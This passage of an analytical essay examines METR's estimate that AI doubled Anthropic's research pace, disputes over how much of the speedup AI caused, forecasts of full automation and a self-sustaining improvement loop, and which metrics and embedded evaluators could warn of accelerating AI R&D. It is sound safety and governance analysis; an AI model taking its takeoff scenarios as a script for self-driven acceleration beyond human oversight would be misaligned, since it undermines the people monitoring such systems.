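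According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This rival explanation was important to exclude because a company that enlarges its training runs more quickly gets better models without doing better research. METR's conclusion leaves open how much experiment compute and new training methods contributed.

As Cotra points out, outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. They don't know whether the figure came from a calculation or from a general impression of the interviews and data.

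Attributing a share of the acceleration to AI is also slightly ambiguous. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8x if the causes add, or to 2^0.8 (1.74x) if they multiply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, put AI's contribution at 1.7x. That leaves a factor of about 1.2 for everything else.

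In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI contributed only 1.2x in May. If Anthropic's overall pace had already doubled by then, other causes must have contributed about 1.7x, and their contribution must have shrunk to 1.2x by November while AI's grew by the same factor. This is possible, since a new training method may bring large gains at first and smaller ones later, but it would be quite a coincidence. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that the lasting acceleration reached 2x only recently. That reading avoids the coincidence, because AI's growing contribution could then explain the rise by itself.

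### Working backward from a doubled pace

Cotra approaches the question from the other end. If AI has doubled the overall pace, how much faster must it have made the researchers?

She first converts the doubling of the overall pace into a speedup in software progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so software has to speed up by more than the total does. She estimates that the necessary speedup is about 2.5x if software supplies two thirds of normal progress, and about 3x if it supplies half. She widens the range to 2x to 3x because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

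The second step converts the software speedup into a labour multiple. Cotra assumes labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each gets an exponent of 0.5. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the labour multiple must be the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x.

In her last step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose research has run at 2.5 times its normal speed for four months. It has used up ten months' worth of ideas, while chips and staff have had only four months to grow, so AI has to make up for six months of missing growth. If experiment compute normally triples in a year, it grows by a factor of 1.73 in six months. Labour counts as much as compute in this model, so AI would need to provide another 1.73x of uplift. This raises the required uplift from 2.5², or 6.25x, to about 10.8x, even without counting the missing growth in staff. Cotra's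 own figure is roughly 10x, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the last step. In the starting case, the pace of progress doubles entirely because of AI, software supplies two thirds of normal progress, labour has an exponent of 0.5, and experiment compute follows its earlier trend.

| Assumption changed | Software speedup needed | Researcher uplift needed |
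| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.5x | 6.3x |
| AI raised the overall pace to only 1.3x | 1.45x | 2.1x |
| AI raised the overall pace to only 1.8x | 2.2x | 4.8x |
| AI raised the overall pace to 3x | 4x | 16x |
| Software supplies half of normal progress | 3x | 9x |
| Labour exponent of 0.7 | 2.5x | 3.7x |
| Labour exponent of 0.3 | 2.5x | 21x |
| Experiment compute at twice its old path | 2.5x | 3.1x |

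METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. That uncertainty alone makes the estimate range from 2.1x to 16x, and varying the exponent changes it by a similar amount.

Cotra notes that her 10x agrees surprisingly well with the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported informally. This is weak support, because her calculation could have matched almost any report between 2x and 20x. In METR's example of an engineer who writes documents and code, a reported 12x corresponds to a 4.8x gain in value, which is also within Cotra's range of 4x to 9x.

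The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did, but it can serve as a consistency check. If AI doubled the pace and experiment compute stayed on its old path, a good independent measure of researcher uplift should give a high number. The best such measure so far, Kwa's estimate from code output in the second quarter, gives only about 2.5x. Researchers may have sped up a great deal since then, AI may have caused less of the doubling than METR thinks, or experiment compute may not have stayed on its old path.

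### Why faster researchers would get more chips

Tadepalli argues for the third possibility, using Greenblatt's rule, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more experiments worth running, and each additional chip becomes more useful. A sensible company moves chips to research until it restores the earlier balance between labour and compute. If the price per chip stays the same however many the company uses, an uplift of K justifies K times as much experiment compute.

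Research speed then rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, AI contributes 55% of that gain and the additional compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%:

- AI: 0.55 × 80% = 44%
- additional experiment compute: 0.45 × 80% = 36%
- other causes: 20%

The first line is the basis for the claim that AI's share is below half.

Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes a researcher at Anthropic who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. METR also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true because Anthropic can give its researchers more compute.

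The weakest assumption is that the price of compute is constant. Chips are scarce, and using more of them for experiments leaves fewer for training the next model or serving customers, so each additional chip costs the company more. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts this and calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. If the cost rose that steeply, an uplift of 2.5x would justify only about 30% more experiment compute. Tadepalli also considers whether Anthropic was too slow to reallocate its chips. For AI's share to be 80%, Anthropic must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, since the company constantly has to decide how to use its compute.

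Josh You's figures give some reason to doubt so large a shift, though a smaller one is much more plausible. Growth from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of close to $40 billion is a little over 4x a year. If that growth was steady, Anthropic's total compute budget did not start growing faster in 2026, and additional compute for experiments had to be taken from other uses. With an uplift of 2.5x, Tadepalli's full adjustment would make the share of compute that goes to experiments 2.5 times as large. That is impossible if experiments already took more than 40% of the total. If they took 30%, it would require deep cuts to everything else, from 70% of the total to 25%.

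Anthropic could show whether its experiment compute has outgrown its old trend. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Publishing the same breakdown for each quarter since early 2025 would let readers make the comparison.

### Whether the additional chips count as AI's effect

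Even with perfect data on compute, people could disagree about AI's share of the acceleration, because the effects of labour and compute multiply. If AI gives labour an uplift of 2.5x and experiment compute also grows 2.5-fold, research goes 2.5 times as fast. It would go 1.66 times as fast with the uplift alone and 1.51 times as fast with the compute alone. The separate gains of 0.66 and 0.51 add up to less than the joint gain of 1.5, and how to divide the remaining 0.33 between AI and compute is a matter of choice.

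| How AI's share is defined | Share of the joint gain | Share after METR's 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from adding AI to the old amount of compute | 44% | 35% |
| Tadepalli's split on a logarithmic scale | 55% | 44% |
| Loss from removing AI but keeping the new compute | 66% | 53% |
| Loss from removing AI and the compute it justified | 100% | 80% |

All four rows describe the same research at the same company. Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half holds only in the first two. The last row gives METR's figure. According to Barlark, Tadepalli's charitable guess is that METR counted the additional compute as an effect of AI.

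The definition METR may have used is reasonable for asking what would have happened without AI, since Anthropic would then have had little reason to shift chips to experiments that nobody had time to write. But using it requires showing that AI caused the shift. A company that planned years ago to build larger clusters would have had the chips anyway, so crediting them to AI would exaggerate its effect.

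Whether to count the additional chips hardly matters for Anthropic's threshold. Leaving them out is natural because the policy lists more compute as an alternative cause, but the threshold only requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Most people would call 44% substantial, and probably 35% too.

The cause of the acceleration matters much more for forecasting. A company can move chips from other uses to experiments only until it runs out of chips it is willing to move. After that, experiment compute can grow no faster than the company's total compute, while AI's help with labour may keep increasing. If 36% of the acceleration came from moving chips, part of the recent gain can't be repeated. Tadepalli also concludes that the argument favours restricting the compute used for R&D, since restrictions would then slow acceleration more than METR's attribution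 suggests.

This affects Cotra's calculation most. If experiment compute rises in proportion to researcher uplift, software progress speeds up by the full uplift instead of its square root. Doubling the overall pace then requires an uplift of 2.5x instead of 6.3x. This equals Kwa's estimate from code output, so the code counts and METR's doubling would be consistent after all. The match is partly luck, since both numbers depend on rough assumptions. Still, inferring researcher uplift from the pace of progress requires knowing how experiment compute changed.

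### What forecasters had expected

Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast less than three months before METR's assessment, using a model of AI progress that they run with different settings for different members of the group. Even the most aggressive settings, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

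They looked for the error in both the model's settings and its structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. They did infer that each additional point on the ECI had recently raised uplift by a larger proportion than earlier points did, so a model fitted to the earlier relation would have underestimated how much the 2026 AI models could help researchers. In the runs that reach 1.7x by November, the AI usually also has better "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) than they had expected. In the median run, its research taste matched a typical human researcher's by September.

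Greenblatt's forecast for the year, which Mowshowitz gives as 1.15x to 1.3x, fits Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6x uplift from Mythos Preview, so the formula could be sound and the uplift estimate too low. Tadepalli's argument suggests another possible source of error, since a 1.6x uplift with a matching increase in experiment compute would give 1.4x overall, already above Greenblatt's range.

A forecast can also miss because the measurement is wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3x. If 80% of that came from AI, AI's contribution would be about 1.24x, well inside Greenblatt's range. Someone who trusted the old models would respond to METR's noisy estimate by settling between 1.2x and 1.7x. Lifland and colleagues instead moved most of the way to METR's estimate, and all of them now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers.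 That is defensible if they had little confidence in their model to begin with, and METR had seen evidence that they had not seen. But much of their new forecast then depends on a guess whose reasons are secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but complains that it came months late. He asks whether forecasters are really so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI graph. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. Both complaints seem fair, because people whose opinions move this far on one report were probably too confident before it and may be too confident now.

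### Faster research and a self-sustaining loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating by itself until it produces superintelligence. Davidson considers the evidence for the first strong, because AI was better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He changed his mind only moderately about the second.

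The second depends on a loop in which better models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort and so produces better models. If each round of improvement is half as large as the last, one initial point of progress leads to two points in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the loop fades. If each round is slightly larger than the last, progress keeps accelerating even with fixed compute. A doubled pace is compatible with either case.

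Davidson asks what the past year revealed about each link:

- **From better models to more labour.** A moderate rise in ECI seems to have brought a large rise in useful labour, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From labour to total effort.** Labour has sped up progress about twofold without compute stopping it, which he thinks rules out the view that compute is a strict bottleneck. It could still become one later, and he always found that version the most plausible.
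- **From effort to better models.** Some of the speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. This link therefore looks a little stronger too.

The second of these inferences conflicts with Tadepalli's argument. Davidson writes that labour growth accelerated but compute growth did not. If experiment compute rose along with labour, the past year did not test what labour can do alone, and the strict bottleneck remains possible. Josh You's totals seem to support Davidson's claim, but they don't show how Anthropic divided its chips between experiments and other uses.

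Another possible obstacle is that some algorithms may only work, or only show their value, at larger training scales. Automated researchers with a fixed amount of training compute would then run out of improvements to find. METR saw no coming bottleneck, which Davidson counts as evidence against this, though that analysis is redacted.

His framework also implies that disputing the 80% gives a sceptic only limited reassurance. If AI supplied less of the additional labour than METR thinks, something else made research more productive, which strengthens the last link of the loop. This applies to new training methods, which get more progress from the same effort, but not to chips that Anthropic moved to research, which only increase the effort.

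Davidson thinks the loop could either fade or sustain itself, and is less convinced than Lifland and colleagues that it will sustain itself. He adds that full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop fades, and that society could not handle even that. The difference affects how much time a company has after its warning system goes off. The company would have roughly the time it estimates from the current pace if the loop fades, but less with every model if the loop sustains itself.

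### Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over

Everyone in this dispute accepts that Anthropic's models improved faster, but sceptics question what they improved at. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which suit reinforcement learning best.

A company could therefore raise its scores quickly by improving its reinforcement learning, without any help from AI and without its models becoming much better at deciding what to study. On this reading, the doubling is real, but some of it comes from better training methods, and the models' usefulness to researchers has grown less than the doubling suggests.

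The sceptical case is weaker for AI research than for most other work, because a lot of AI research is easy to check. A researcher can measure whether a training script runs faster or whether a new method reaches the same score with less compute. AI could greatly speed up this checkable work while remaining poor at open-ended work. That weakness would slow AI's effects on the rest of the economy more than it slowed the development of better models.

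Work that is hard to check could still limit the acceleration later. Once AI handles the checkable work, people spend most of their time on the rest, so further gains on checkable tasks speed up research less and less. The researcher who was short only of ideas and compute may already have been in that position. If the sceptics are right, researcher uplift at Anthropic should level off while its models' benchmark scores keep rising. Lifland and colleagues infer the opposite for 2026, with uplift growing faster per point of ECI, but they rely on METR's estimate and reports from Anthropic's staff, the two sources a sceptic would question.

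## Which measures could give warning in advance

METR dates the start of the speedup in Anthropic's research to about a year before outsiders saw a careful estimate of it. Researchers had meanwhile proposed measures that might show a speedup sooner. The record of 2025 and 2026 allows a rough test of which kinds would have helped.

### Fourteen metrics for companies to track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Five come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring everyday research, and four from company records of staff, compute, spending and AI agents' permissions. Four metrics concern only oversight, meaning how well people can still check and control AI's work. The other ten relate to how far AI has automated research or how fast it is progressing.

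Chan and colleagues describe two of the metrics as leading indicators, and both are capability tests. One scores AI on research tasks, and the other compares AI alone with people alone and with people who use AI. They warn that many of the other metrics are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already occurred.

However, whether a metric leads or lags depends on what a company wants to foresee. Researchers' use of time lags automation, because it changes only after they hand work to AI. It can still lead the pace of progress, because the time they save takes a while to produce better models. Some of these metrics that lag automation could therefore give early enough warning of a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns the pace of progress.

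To measure AI's performance on research tasks, a company would test each model on software engineering, machine learning experiments, replicating papers, and choosing which ideas to try. It would report human scores alongside the model's, and a time horizon for tasks where it knows how long people take. Companies already publish many such results, so this is easy, but most existing tests cover engineering and saturate quickly. Anthropic cites CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models scored about 20% in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

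A company could record how its researchers spend their time by installing software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens. The categories would include debugging, designing experiments, meetings, prompting AI and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would count a shift from doing research to directing and checking AI as strong evidence of automation. Someone would have to write the software and address privacy concerns, and the software would miss any thinking done away from a screen. But it would provide the data on coding time that was missing from Kwa's estimate, which relied on code output.

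The third metric is simple accounting:

capital share = (compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

If AI takes over researchers' work, spending should shift from salaries to compute. But spending also shifts this way when a company buys more chips for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on everything else, so its capital share, the fraction spent on compute, is 80%. If compute spending quadruples in a year, which is You's estimate for Anthropic, and other spending doubles, the capital share rises to 89% without any automation. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of compute use. If AI is taking over research, the compute that runs models for the company's own staff should grow faster than the compute that serves customers.

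Staff numbers are probably an even worse early sign. Human labour may become more valuable until AI can do the last few tasks, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

### Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs

METR has suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Chan and colleagues include a measure of algorithmic efficiency, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score.

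Algorithmic efficiency is a promising measure because it should grow much faster if the pace of progress doubles. In the example in Anthropic's policy, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year and 27 times as efficient in a year of doubled progress. Over one quarter, that is a gain of 2.3x instead of 1.3x, which even a rough measurement could detect. Researchers can also measure many improvements in small experiments before the company uses them to train a large model.

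Small experiments can mislead, though. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at one training scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A quarter's discoveries could therefore look ordinary at first and later prove very valuable, or the reverse.

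A company also can't tell from efficiency gains alone what caused them, so it helps to track spending on inputs. If efficiency starts improving faster while experiment compute and staff grow at their old rates, AI's help becomes a more likely explanation. If experiment compute has also jumped, the company again faces the dispute over how much of the gain to credit to AI and how much to compute.

### Harder tests and signs from inside companies

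Toner and colleagues sort indicators into broad capabilities, tests of AI R&D skills, and signs from inside companies. They expect that the first two may give advance warning of acceleration and that the third may lag behind it. The broad capabilities are the abilities to complete long tasks, handle "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learn new facts and skills on the job. Of these, only the ability to complete long tasks had a well-developed measure, METR's time horizon.

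The signs the workshop proposed tracking inside companies include the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author, and the amount of compute that goes to experiments designed by AI, which would indicate how far a company's leaders trust AI's research taste. Another sign is the gap between the best internal model and the best released one, since a company that gains a research advantage from a model may wait longer to release it.

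Toner and colleagues divide AI research into levels, rising from engineering to conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Evidence about those levels may arrive only shortly before full automation, so they suggest tracking how long AI takes to move from each level to the next.

Anthropic ran an experiment close to the third rung. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company took difficult points in real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another experiment, AI agents spent 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute on a research task and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two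 human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

The first result is more interesting for early warning, because in April Anthropic saw little acceleration in research judgement. What the result shows depends on how the company chose the difficult points. If it favoured points where the researcher's choice had turned out badly, a model would do well even without good judgement. The second task had a score to improve, which suits AI.

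### What would change forecasters' minds

A test gives useful warning only if its result would change people's expectations. For its 2025 pilot study on AI R&D acceleration, METR worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. They estimated the probability that AI progress would run at three times its earlier pace for two years before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in those two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

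The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical result in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, closing most of the gap. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

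Experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters doubted it would be likely even then. But the panel's agreement would probably come too late to serve as a warning.

The pilot's sample is tiny, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, but it still shows a problem with waiting for the most convincing test. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. At that time, the longest horizons METR had reported were about a working week, and its tasks were mostly well specified. A company that waited for AI to win at month-long, open-ended projects might have waited until after a 2x threshold was crossed. The forecasters' 3x threshold is much more demanding, since a year at 2x would have to be followed by a year at 4x to meet their definition.

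### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, measured as the share of research tasks at each level of automation. Alongside this, it published measures of how it oversees AI agents and allocates compute. Epoch AI has published a taxonomy for measuring research automation, which divides a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

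Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If the current trend continues, Todd projects, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and the company could plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Todd adds that this agrees with other methods.

Such a measure could give good warning if the company weighted each task by the working time it originally took. Suppose AI does a share s of the old work with no human time and doesn't help with the rest. Researcher uplift is then 1/(1 − s), which Greenblatt's rule converts into an overall pace.

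| Share of old working time automated | Researcher uplift | Overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2x | 1.3x |
| 60% | 2.5x | 1.4x |
| 80% | 5x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 10x | 2.7x |
| 95% | 20x | 3.8x |

When the share reaches 50%, the pace has risen by less than a third, and it doesn't double until the share reaches about 81%. A company could therefore agree in advance to start preparing at 50%. In the table, going from 80% to 90% adds more to the pace than going from 0% to 50%, so extrapolating the share in a straight line is dangerous.

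In practice the conversion would be much rougher. People spend time instructing agents and checking their work, which lowers the uplift. A step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale may also be harder than one from 2 to 3, so a steady trend in the ratings might not continue. The list of tasks can also become outdated. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so a company could automate nearly everything on an old list and still depend on people.

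The opposite error, missing a real acceleration, is more worrying. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate most tasks while one human task, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the pace of research. If AI then learned that task, progress could speed up dramatically, but a metric based on sixty equally weighted tasks would change by less than two percentage points.

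### The measures compared by date

METR dates the start of Anthropic's faster pace to October 2025 and considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July 2026. The table compares the measures with these dates.

| Measure | First pointed to a large speedup | Outsiders could see it | What a cautious reader could have concluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizons | March 2025 | March 2025 | Models were improving faster, probably for reasons other than AI's help |
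| Controlled trials | Never | July 2025 and February 2026 | Early tools slowed some developers down, and the later effect was unclear |
| Refusals to work without AI | Late 2025 | February 2026 | Developers relied on AI more, by an unknown amount |
| Code output at Anthropic | End of 2025 (2.5x) | June 2026 | Uplift had probably risen, but the pace need not have doubled |
| Staff surveys at Anthropic | March 2026 (4x) | April 2026 | The gain was worth investigating and probably overstated |
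| Internal capability scores, one new model | April 2026 | April 2026 | The jump could be a fluke, catching up or a larger training run |
| Public capability scores | June 2026 | June 2026 | Anthropic was speeding up or catching up, and the industry was on trend |
| Internal capability scores, several models | August 2026 (just below 2x) | November 2026 | Anthropic's pace had probably about doubled |
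| Automation levels at Anthropic | September 2026 | September 2026 | AI did much of the research, with an uncertain effect on the pace |

None of these measures clearly predicted the acceleration at Anthropic before it began. Only time horizons moved before October 2025, and they reflected an earlier speedup that AI probably didn't cause. Several measures moved before July 2026, so a company that acted on them could have had some warning of the threshold.

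### Late measurements and late disclosure

Public capability scores were available immediately, but they showed a faster trend at Anthropic only about eight months after the date METR gives for the change. No disclosure rule would have shortened that delay much.

Code output rose early, but Anthropic disclosed the rise more than five months later. The estimate from internal scores became public in METR's assessment, 113 days after the July models. Staff survey results were published soonest, with only a few weeks between the March poll and the system card.

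METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists "internal monitoring for signs of acceleration" among the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February risk report. By the end of March, someone inside the company could have compared the quarter's 5.8-fold code output with the survey's 4x. Under the simple model for code and Greenblatt's rule, these figures imply an overall pace between 1.4x and 1.8x. The comparison would have given about three and a half months' notice before the July models, which is useful but less than the six months that new safeguards might take.

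Whether the survey result would have seemed like a warning depends on how much researchers' productivity must rise to double the pace of research. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its own pace this way would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research disputed this and put the figure at around 5x, which would mean the observed uplift was already close to the threshold. Redwood also understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about 8x.

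If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, Anthropic's 40x corresponds to a labour exponent of only about 0.25. At that exponent, the 12x that staff reported in October would raise the pace only to 1.6x. METR's estimates imply that AI alone contributed 1.7x to 1.8x, so Anthropic's conversion probably understated the speedup, unless researchers got more experiment compute than it assumed. Publishing a figure quickly gives little warning if the company misjudges how much acceleration it implies.

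### What one episode can establish

Code output looks good in the table partly because we already know that METR found an acceleration. Many other things at Anthropic rose steeply in the same year, including compute spending and revenue, and with hindsight each could pass for a leading indicator. The table is therefore weak grounds for ranking the measures or concluding that companies should count code.

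Someone who looks back for a measure that seemed to predict an acceleration will almost always find one, even if none of the measures has any predictive value. Suppose a company tracks 14 measures, and each has a 20% chance of rising sharply in a given year for reasons unrelated to research speed. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one rises sharply that year is 96%.

Judging an indicator also requires cases in which it rose but research did not accelerate. No public comparison covers similar companies whose code output grew eightfold without an acceleration. The outcome at Anthropic is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3x. At that pace, the most dramatic indicators would have been the most misleading.

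Expert expectations are not a safe substitute. METR (2025) called its controlled trial method "promising for early warning of AI R&D automation". That judgement was sensible at the time, but within six months developers' refusals had made the follow-up unreliable. A convincing argument for a new indicator in 2026 therefore shouldn't count for too much.

A fairer test would record several indicators at several companies now, along with the level at which each would count as a warning, and later compare them with changes in the pace of AI research. Three or four companies would still be a small sample, but nobody could pick the best-fitting indicator after seeing the results.

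### Early alarms and late certainty

A company can get a warning sooner if it accepts more false alarms. The break test that Ho and colleagues applied to capability scores took two to three months to detect a doubling, and it gave a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed.

Suppose a doubling has a 10% chance of beginning in any half-year, and an early signal goes off in 90% of the half-years when one begins and 40% of those when none does. If the signal goes off, the probability of a doubling rises to 20%. If two such independent signals go off, it rises to 36%, and with three it rises to 56%. Real signals would add less because they share causes. For example, code output, staff survey results and refusals to work without AI can all rise because people enjoy using agents.

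A probability of 20% is too low to justify stopping a training run, but it may be enough to start on security upgrades. If being caught unprepared is ten times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, a company should prepare whenever the probability exceeds 10%, so a single alarm would be enough. It would then prepare unnecessarily about once every 17 months, and staff may stop taking the alarms seriously, especially if each one delays their work. The first response should therefore be small. Larger measures could wait until slower evidence, such as the scores of several models, confirms the alarm.

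The company also needs to commit to its responses in advance, because someone who has to interpret an ambiguous signal under competitive pressure can nearly always find a reason to wait for the next model. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A threshold that includes expected progress, like the one Anthropic declared met in November, allows an earlier response, but only if the company has said which evidence would change its expectation.

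### What outsiders can see at other companies

Nearly all the internal data so far comes from Anthropic, but OpenAI has also published an account of how AI accelerates its research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist at the same time described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. On 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an AI "research intern", a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

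eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* discusses another of the company's figures, 3.1 workdays. It measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace. Like a count of code, it could rise early without the additional work being worth much.

OpenAI's threshold may give earlier warning than Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues quote the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, which defines a "High" level of AI self-improvement as equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One extra colleague each would at most roughly double the company's research labour, which would raise the overall pace to about 1.3x by Greenblatt's rule. OpenAI could therefore reach its "High" level well before its progress doubled, but it would need a good measure of uplift to know that it had.

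Outsiders can see less at Google DeepMind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in early 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. But that figure covers all of Google, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to uplift. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

No Chinese developer appears to have published comparable internal data, so outside analysts mostly rely on the scores of released models. Those scores come late and, as at Anthropic, make it hard to tell whether research is speeding up or the developer is just catching up. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies consider collecting intelligence on automation at foreign companies.

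Laws could give outsiders somewhat more information. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but Toner and colleagues find that existing laws do little to reveal the indicators they propose. They suggest that companies give detailed confidential reports to government and more general ones to the public. They also warn that strict requirements could backfire, because companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to disclose. The most useful data is often the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate research test results as low in sensitivity and the breakdown of compute use as high, but outsiders would need that breakdown to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips.

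### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see sensitive data without making it public. In September, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, including the three in its snapshot. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

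In November, OpenAI described its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could make disclosure much faster. An evaluator with continuous access could notice a rise in code output or efficiency within weeks, instead of reconstructing it a year later. But a requested delay would do more harm as research speeds up. Companies could reduce that harm by letting evaluators state immediately whether they think a threshold has been crossed, and negotiating the supporting details afterwards.

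Access helps evaluators less with interpreting evidence than with obtaining it. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret the redacted evidence. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn quickly that an indicator has jumped but still need months, and several more models, to establish how much faster the company is progressing.
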